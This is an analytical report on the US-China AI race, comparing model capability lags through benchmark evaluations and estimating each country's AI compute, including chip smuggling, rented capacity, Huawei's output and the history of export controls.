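The critics accept part of the case. Anthropic wants the United States to export more of its AI, and Mowshowitz wants the world to use American software. They object to relying on chips. Hiscott points out that Huawei's 5G equipment works only with Huawei's software, whereas an Nvidia chip can run anyone's model. Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they produced in 2024 on American hardware, but this did not make them customers for American models. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's executive order on AI exports, has acknowledged that data centres abroad subsidised by the United States could end up running Chinese models. He suggests bringing American model developers into the deals.

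Pottinger and Tobin answer Lutnick by citing Nortel and Lucent, two Western telecoms equipment makers that bet heavily on China. Huawei absorbed their expertise, displaced them in China and then beat them abroad. China has pursued technological self-reliance for decades, so its developers' dependence on Nvidia would probably be temporary too.

If AI is going to change the balance of power soon, the chips that Chinese developers receive now would matter more than whose software they use in 2035. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks himself endorsed the AI companies' forecast of AGI within Trump's second term, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI as an ordinary market.

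A short lead can also be valuable without AGI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can independently find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The country that gets such a model first has some months to repair its own systems or break into other people's.

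The market-share argument is therefore most convincing for countries that could buy from either side, and weakest for China, which is the main rival as well as a customer. Money may explain the sales to China as well as any theory does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly pressed the White House to allow them, and the government was to take 25% of the revenue.

### Who gains from the race story

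Nvidia is not the only company with an interest in how Washington thinks about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes years of lobbying that appealed to the fear of losing. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment company Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic favoring tighter chip controls and Nvidia looser ones.

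Transformer also doubts that China is racing towards AGI in the way Americans describe. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. Beijing's March 2026 five-year plan refers only to exploring paths towards general AI, and the government has made no concerted attempt to centralise the country's compute. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported research groups that appear to have influenced Biden's chip controls, so some of its criticism is directed at its funder's allies.

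Anthropic wants a larger American lead partly because it fears that a close race would push companies to release models with less testing. But describing AI as a race for the lead may also do harm. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

The critics may still be right about the lead. Nvidia's chips outperform Huawei's regardless of who profits from the comparison, and scholars with no chips or models to sell have made much the same argument as Anthropic. Transformer's evidence weakens one reason for caring about the lead, the fear that China is about to reach AGI first and dominate permanently. It does not ease concerns about adoption or exports, where China has ambitious plans.

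China's limited interest in AGI may also be partly due to its shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on compute. If they could buy more chips, they might be more willing to make that bet.

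## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The critics' first premise, that the United States leads in AI now, is true of models. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model to top its capability index since 2023. The best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Estimates of the gap for 2026 range from under two months to about eight, even for models released within a few months of each other. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the tests measure.

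### From test scores to months

Analysts measure the lag by scoring both countries' models on the same scale, then counting the months between a Chinese model's release and the earlier release of the first American model to reach its score.

The scale is the hard part. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, differ in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them. One solution comes from school exams and is called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

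P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, it has a one-half chance of succeeding. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, so a model can be placed on the scale without taking every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

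Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, is an example of how the lag is calculated. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) uses Epoch's method to estimate K3's score at 155.5. That is slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released 5.3 months before K3, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months before it. Since GPT-5.4 Pro was the first American model to reach K3's score, the lag is 4.4 months. But K3 scored much closer to the older model, so 5.3 months is also a fair estimate. Trend lines drawn through each country's best models give a lag of 6.1 months.

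K3's score is also uncertain. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, and at 14 points a year, the American frontier takes almost four months to cross that range. A difference of a month or two between published lags therefore means little.

All of these figures measure past gaps. The time China needs to match today's best American model may differ, and will be longer if Chinese models improve more slowly. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement in April 2026.

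### A government's tests and the public's votes

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had made it look about as good as American models that were two months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 came within six percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the mathematics and science tests but was far behind on three others. It scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles; 44% against 78% on PortBench, which involves rewriting software tools in another programming language; and 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking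 did slightly better than GPT-5 on one mathematics test but solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks against GPT-5's 73.5%.

On CAISI's overall scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Two of the three tests on which V4 did worst are not public, so outsiders cannot check them fully, but this also prevents developers from training models on the questions. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls on China, so a Chinese developer might reasonably want an independent evaluation. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

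CAISI's cost comparison is less informative. It covered only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI excluded those that were much weaker or cost much more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. V4 was therefore competitive with a cheap American model of similar ability, but the comparison does not show how much a company would save by switching from GPT-5.5. The result was still an improvement for DeepSeek, whose earlier models lagged on both cost and performance when CAISI tested them in 2025.

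In its V4 evaluation, CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a steady gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* drew a stronger conclusion from the evaluation, that Chinese models were losing ground.

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* gives a much smaller gap between the two countries' best models, 39 points on Arena, or "2.7%". Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Its scores work like chess ratings and follow the same 400-point rule as CAISI's, except that the odds are of winning a vote. The chance that a voter prefers the American model is

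P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

A 39-point lead on Arena means the American model wins about 56 votes in 100, leaving ties aside. The "2.7%" figure, which is 39 divided by a score of about 1,450, means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the American model would still win 56% of the votes, but its lead would be almost 9%.

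CAISI's and Arena's results can both be right. Many everyday questions are easy enough for either model, so Arena votes often depend on clarity and style, while CAISI includes tasks that strong models still fail. Arena is a better guide to whether someone using a chatbot would notice the difference. CAISI's tests are more relevant to the things that worry governments, such as hacking or long technical tasks.

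### Three Chinese releases in the summer of 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model six months older in overall ability and one four months older in hacking. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. The strongest open-weight models of the summer were Chinese.

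Kimi K3 followed in July and looked like a bigger step. Moonshot said it was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then a week old, on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also came third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and scaling01 converts that result into a lag of less than two months. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, and K3 is strong at coding.

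Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test called ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asks it to build attacks from them. K3 did not turn any of the flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target's machine. The best models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. ExploitBench is public, unlike CAISI's PortBench, so the evidence of a large gap does not depend on secret tests.

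A month later, GLM-5.3 made up much of this ground. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that these were Z.ai's own figures. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar view of the model's strength in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, finding that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. CAISI had earlier measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3.

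GLM-5.3 also did well in ordinary software work. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on an outside test of difficult engineering projects.

The table sets out the lags at the time of each release.

| Chinese model | Released | What the comparison covers | American model of similar strength | Lag |
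|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch's method | between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | ExploitBench | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 4 months |

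The lag probably shrank between April and August, though the table's rows use different tests. After a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity, and the table supports this. But the United States still had the stronger hacking models, since Mythos 5 was well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building attacks.

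American models then improved quickly. In its November newsletter, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. The best available Chinese figure on the same index is scaling01's estimate for K3, which is more than 18 points lower. An American model first passed K3's score in March, so if K3 were still the best Chinese model in December, the lag would be nine months. GLM-5.3 may well be better than K3 overall, which would make the lag shorter. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives a lag of up to nine months.

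The lag drops when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one, so measuring it on the day of a Chinese release gives a low figure.

When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months also means a larger gap in capability. Claude Fable 5 scored 160 in June, so Anthropic's best public model gained 14 points in five months, as much as the frontier had been gaining in a year. The effect was already visible in the spring, when Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only four months behind closed ones but 8 points behind on the index. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months of progress.

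### Models that the public cannot use

Most comparisons use release dates, but a company may have a model long before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it, and the public got nothing of similar strength until Fable 5 in June. GLM-5.3's lag in building attacks is about four months if measured from the announcement, and about five and a half if measured from February.

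scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to have caught up in July because American companies were holding back their best models while they waited to learn what the government would allow. That fits what happened next, when OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger models in the autumn. American companies also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap.

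Chinese developers have unreleased models too. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested it, and nobody outside the company knows how long it had the model before that. A fair comparison would use the date each model finished training, which companies rarely publish. American companies have probably held back more, so the usual figures likely understate their lead.

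### Tuning to the test

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks very similar to those in a benchmark, or by publishing only the benchmarks on which it does well. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3 included no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained for.

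A Chinese model can fall further behind on a private test for reasons other than tuning to public ones. DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, and by 16 on PortBench, a private one. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped about as much between the two tests, from 73% to 41%, as V4 did, from 74% to 44%. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from middling ones. American companies also have good reason to tune their models to popular tests, so tuning makes the gap look smaller only if Chinese developers do it more. There is clearer evidence that companies make their models look better by choosing which benchmarks to publish, and outside testing corrects for that.

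### Distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model by sending it many thousands of questions and training its own model to give similar answers, or by using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Companies do this legitimately with their own models. The American complaint is that Chinese developers have secretly distilled models whose owners forbid it.

According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from, to collect answers from American models. Anthropic has also reported several times that it traced such campaigns to Chinese companies. Researchers at Graphistry, a security software company, suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for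 comment (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

The evidence that Chinese developers collected American outputs is fairly strong, because American companies can see the accounts and traffic on their own systems. It is far less clear how much this helped. The House investigation says that "much" of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, but counting suspicious accounts cannot show how good a Chinese model would have been without the outputs they collected. scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, which might be a sign of distillation. The same pattern would appear if catching up were easier than leading, or if Chinese developers had concentrated on the kinds of tasks the index measures.

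The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because American companies block many requests for help with attacks, which leaves anyone copying their models with few good examples. GLM-5.3's hacking ability is harder to explain by distillation. The best American models on public sale before June, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored about 40% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested them with their outer safeguards switched off. Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3 in August. Differences in how the two ran the test might account for a few points of the gap. Unless Z.ai managed to copy a newer model within about two months, it probably developed a good part of this ability itself.

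If distillation matters, it affects how long the gap will last more than how large it is now. A model that learned from Claude how to find software flaws can still find them. But its developer would have a harder time improving it if American companies closed the fraudulent accounts, and Chinese developers have less computing power to make up the difference.

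## How much computing power each country has

Estimates of the American advantage over China in compute range from about five to one to more than thirteen to one. Some count the chips each country's companies own, some count the chips located in each country, and some count the chips its developers can use anywhere. The choice of measure matters for the critics' second premise, that the American lead rests on advantages, above all compute, that policy can preserve or lose.

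### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. The researchers estimated how many AI chips the main suppliers had sold, mostly from the suppliers' revenue, then assigned the chips to buyers using company disclosures, spending figures and analysts' estimates.

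In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second estimate, using customs records and data on domestic production to work out where chips ended up. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States has therefore received about seven times as much as China. IFP puts the American share at roughly 75%.

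An older count by Epoch AI covered the large clusters of AI chips that researchers had identified by May 2025. It put three-quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because so little about China's computing infrastructure is public. The customs estimate is probably the better guide to where the chips are, since it doesn't depend on researchers identifying individual data centers.

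### From 5% to 10%

Most of the difference between 5% and 10% comes from smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers, which the ownership estimate leaves out. The estimate covers chips that Chinese companies bought openly from Nvidia and AMD, as well as those they bought from Huawei.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese companies legally bought foreign chips equivalent to about 460,000 H100s. It also estimates that Huawei added the equivalent of about 701,000 H100s and nine smaller Chinese companies about 203,000. For smuggled chips, the table below uses the median estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

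The world total at that date was about 20 million H100-equivalents. This includes the smuggled and rented chips, because Nvidia or another supplier sold them. It leaves out only the smaller Chinese makers' chips, which bring the total to 20.2 million.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases abroad | 460,000 | 0.46 million | 2% |
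| Huawei | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Smaller Chinese makers | 203,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 2.02 million | 10% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 3.05 million | 15% |

The second row is close to Epoch's ownership estimate, and the fourth is close to its customs estimate. The exact match at 10% is partly luck, because the customs estimate covers a different period and the smuggling figure is very uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put China's share between 8% and 15%, not counting any computing power it rents.

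An official Chinese government speech, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the speech meant 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaFLOPS, that is 1.6 million H100-equivalents. This is more than the total for chips China bought legally or made itself, but less than the total including smuggled chips.

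### The evidence on smuggling

Epoch AI began with indictments and press investigations, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of this. American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of it as reaching China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

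Reporters and prosecutors probably miss a lot of smuggling. Epoch AI assumed the known cases were about a quarter of the total, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much they trade, gave 700,000. Combining the two simulations produced the estimate of 660,000.

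Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. This estimate covers only one route, and some of those chips may also appear in the known cases.

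ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling is lower, at 452,000, but well within Epoch's range. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both drew on the same earlier work by the Center for a New American Security. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case alone, so another large indictment could change the estimates again. Even the top of Epoch's range is less than a third of what Google owns.

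### Chips that China rents

Chinese developers also rent chips in data centres abroad, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many. ChinaTalk estimated 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, by adding up known and rumoured projects and allowing for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle supplies to ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an upper bound of 9 million and a more likely figure of about 670,000 if press reports are accurate. If the total is between 670,000 and 1.03 million, rented chips provide between a quarter and a third of the compute available to Chinese companies, and the 2.02 million in the table provide the rest.

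ChinaTalk's own total, using its lower smuggling figure, was 2.8 million. A colleague working separately reached almost the same number by estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its models. Both calculations involve a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk's range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

The Johor cluster shows why the ratios differ so much. Its chips count toward an American company's total by ownership, Malaysia's by location, and China's by use. Including rented chips, China could use about 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while the United States had roughly 14.5 million installed, about five times as many.

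The computing power a country's developers use, including rented chips, is the most relevant measure of who can train a strong model this year. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that delay should not be much of an obstacle and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad probably matter more. The reader seems right, since nearly all the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre.

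But the US government can suddenly cut off Chinese developers' access to rented chips by ordering American cloud companies to stop serving them, though it has no such control over Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict chip rentals to Chinese customers.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, estimates how such decisions would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute Chinese companies can use. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud companies as part of a broader bargain with Beijing, the ratio peaks at seven to one in 2027. If it strictly enforces limits on renting, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, the ratio reaches twelve to one that year. These scenarios depend on Rhodium's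 assumptions, but they support the critics' view that policy can quickly change the size of the compute lead.

### What China can make

Without foreign chips, China would depend on its own factories, which have trouble making enough good processors. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die, the share of dies that work is roughly

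yield = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor that measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. About 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip would work, compared with 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor. Because more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would produce more than three times as many good ones. The 70% is an assumption, as outsiders do not know SMIC's true yields.

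Huawei's past output is poor evidence of what SMIC can do. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, before anyone stopped it. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, which contain two dies each, and 600,000 single-die 910B chips. Those chips needed about 2.4 million dies, so TSMC could have supplied nearly all of them even if a fifth had failed in packaging. Much of the compute in the table's Huawei row may therefore come from dies made in Taiwan.

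Memory is an even tighter limit at present. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's expected output in 2026 with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, giving it about 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much memory but to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would still give it about 100 times as much compute. The forecast assumes that CXMT will process 20 times as many wafers for this memory at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025, but CXMT's low yields this autumn suggest a slower start.

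Software then reduces the performance programmers get from the finished chips. On paper, a 910C does 76% as much arithmetic as an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well, according to McGuire. An earlier analysis by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware.

This gap may be easier to close than the others. *Stack battles* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that Huawei has published the code of CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, and offers a plug-in that runs programs written in PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use. Developers can then try Huawei's chips without rewriting everything. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI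 Hardware Claims*. If that is true, the software has improved a good deal since DeepSeek's failed attempt. Bruegel is still unsure whether China can catch up, because developers continue to report serious problems with CANN.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Other American companies also supply AI chips. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google chips in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI, more than twice what Huawei is likely to make in all of 2026.

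McGuire's forecast, made in December 2025 to argue against selling H200s to China, was similar. He expected Huawei to make under 3% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, or about 4% on very aggressive assumptions. These included Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate he had found. Epoch now believes Huawei did make about that many. McGuire's usual assumptions were therefore too low for Huawei, but this hardly affected the comparison because Nvidia makes so much more compute.

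Once Huawei uses up its stock of foreign memory, its position could get worse. Using only Chinese memory, it might make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

On these figures, the American lead in computing power is growing. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would add 44% to the 2.02 million China had at the end of 2025, while Nvidia's 23 million would more than double the world total. To keep a 10% share of that total through 2026, China would need at least another 1.5 million from its smaller chipmakers, smuggling and licensed imports.

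In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a huge increase but still only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Even if Huawei received smuggled memory equal to ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's. In Rhodium's strict-enforcement scenario, the ratio in 2030 is seventeen to one if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and five to one if it grows fast. China's own factories would then matter more than export controls on chips, so controls on the machines and memory those factories need would also matter more.

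China's official plans are more modest than Epoch's optimistic case. The industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI compute by 2030 (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If this figure also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 10 million H100-equivalents, less than half of Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

### One large Chinese data centre

National totals do not show how much compute a developer can bring together for one job. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest in China, gives some idea. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity by counting the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, because cooling limits how much power the computers inside can use. They used the dates when the buildings started running to work out which chips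 Huawei could have installed.

Horinger's three working buildings hold an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, which together are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. A search of China's main data-centre regions found just two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, although it could have missed some.

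The world's largest AI data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity of the largest has doubled every seven months since. Horinger reached 80,000 two years later, in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028, which would leave it further behind the largest. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, but each has half the power of an H100, so together they would only match Horinger's present capacity.

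### Whether the gap matters as much as it looks

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Huawei plans to ship a system with 8,192 chips this year and one with 15,488 later. Large systems suit the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese developers favour. Each chip has less to store and run when a model's parts are spread over thousands of chips, and the messages between chips are small.

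Such links can reduce the time chips spend waiting, but they don't increase how much the chips can compute. A system of 8,192 new Ascends has the raw power of only about 4,100 H100s. It also sends data much faster between neighbouring chips than between distant ones, so its speed depends on how well software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well it does this. Huawei also cannot build enough of these systems. In September it shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

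Chinese chips are also improving. Huawei expects to quadruple performance per chip between 2026 and 2028, and it brought parts of its schedule forward in September (Somala and Bye, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). The start-up Iluvatar reported that its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on some measures (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026), but these were the company's own results, and it had shipped only about 53,000 chips of any kind by mid-2025. Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Nvidia's best chip now does about seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's best, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times next year. Huawei's late-2028 chip should roughly match one that Nvidia released in late 2024.

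Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in compute would suggest. The world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, a country with a seventh of America's compute is about two years behind, yet the best Chinese models trail by only four to nine months. Efficient methods explain part of the difference, and distillation may explain more. A single training run also uses only part of a country's chips, so a Chinese developer can train a strong model by giving up other experiments or serving fewer customers. Total compute is therefore a better guide to how much AI a country can develop and run than to how good its best model will be.

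That weakens the critics' premise but doesn't refute it. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. A developer that has to choose between running experiments and serving customers will probably find fewer new methods than one that has enough compute for both.

H100-equivalents may also exaggerate the gap for inference (running a finished model). China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic slowly. But their memory is fast, and ChinaTalk considers each one arguably better than an H100 at inference. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's 2028 output from Chinese parts would be about 3% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

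Newer chips, however, have a much larger advantage in running AI agents than in raw compute. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. American companies are getting most of the newer chips, so their lead in running agents is probably growing faster than their lead in H100-equivalents.

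## Whether chip sales to China give the lead away

Critics most often cite chip sales to China when they argue that Washington has let its advantages go (their third premise) and will lose its lead as a result (their fourth). Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies. The latest count of deliveries, from August, is about 20,000. China's government held back most of the rest. The sales have therefore barely changed the balance of compute, although Washington was willing to let them change it a good deal.

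### From the first controls to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It closed gaps in these rules in 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the administration added the diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. Trump's Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but took another 18 months to repeal it formally. In the meantime it was unclear which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

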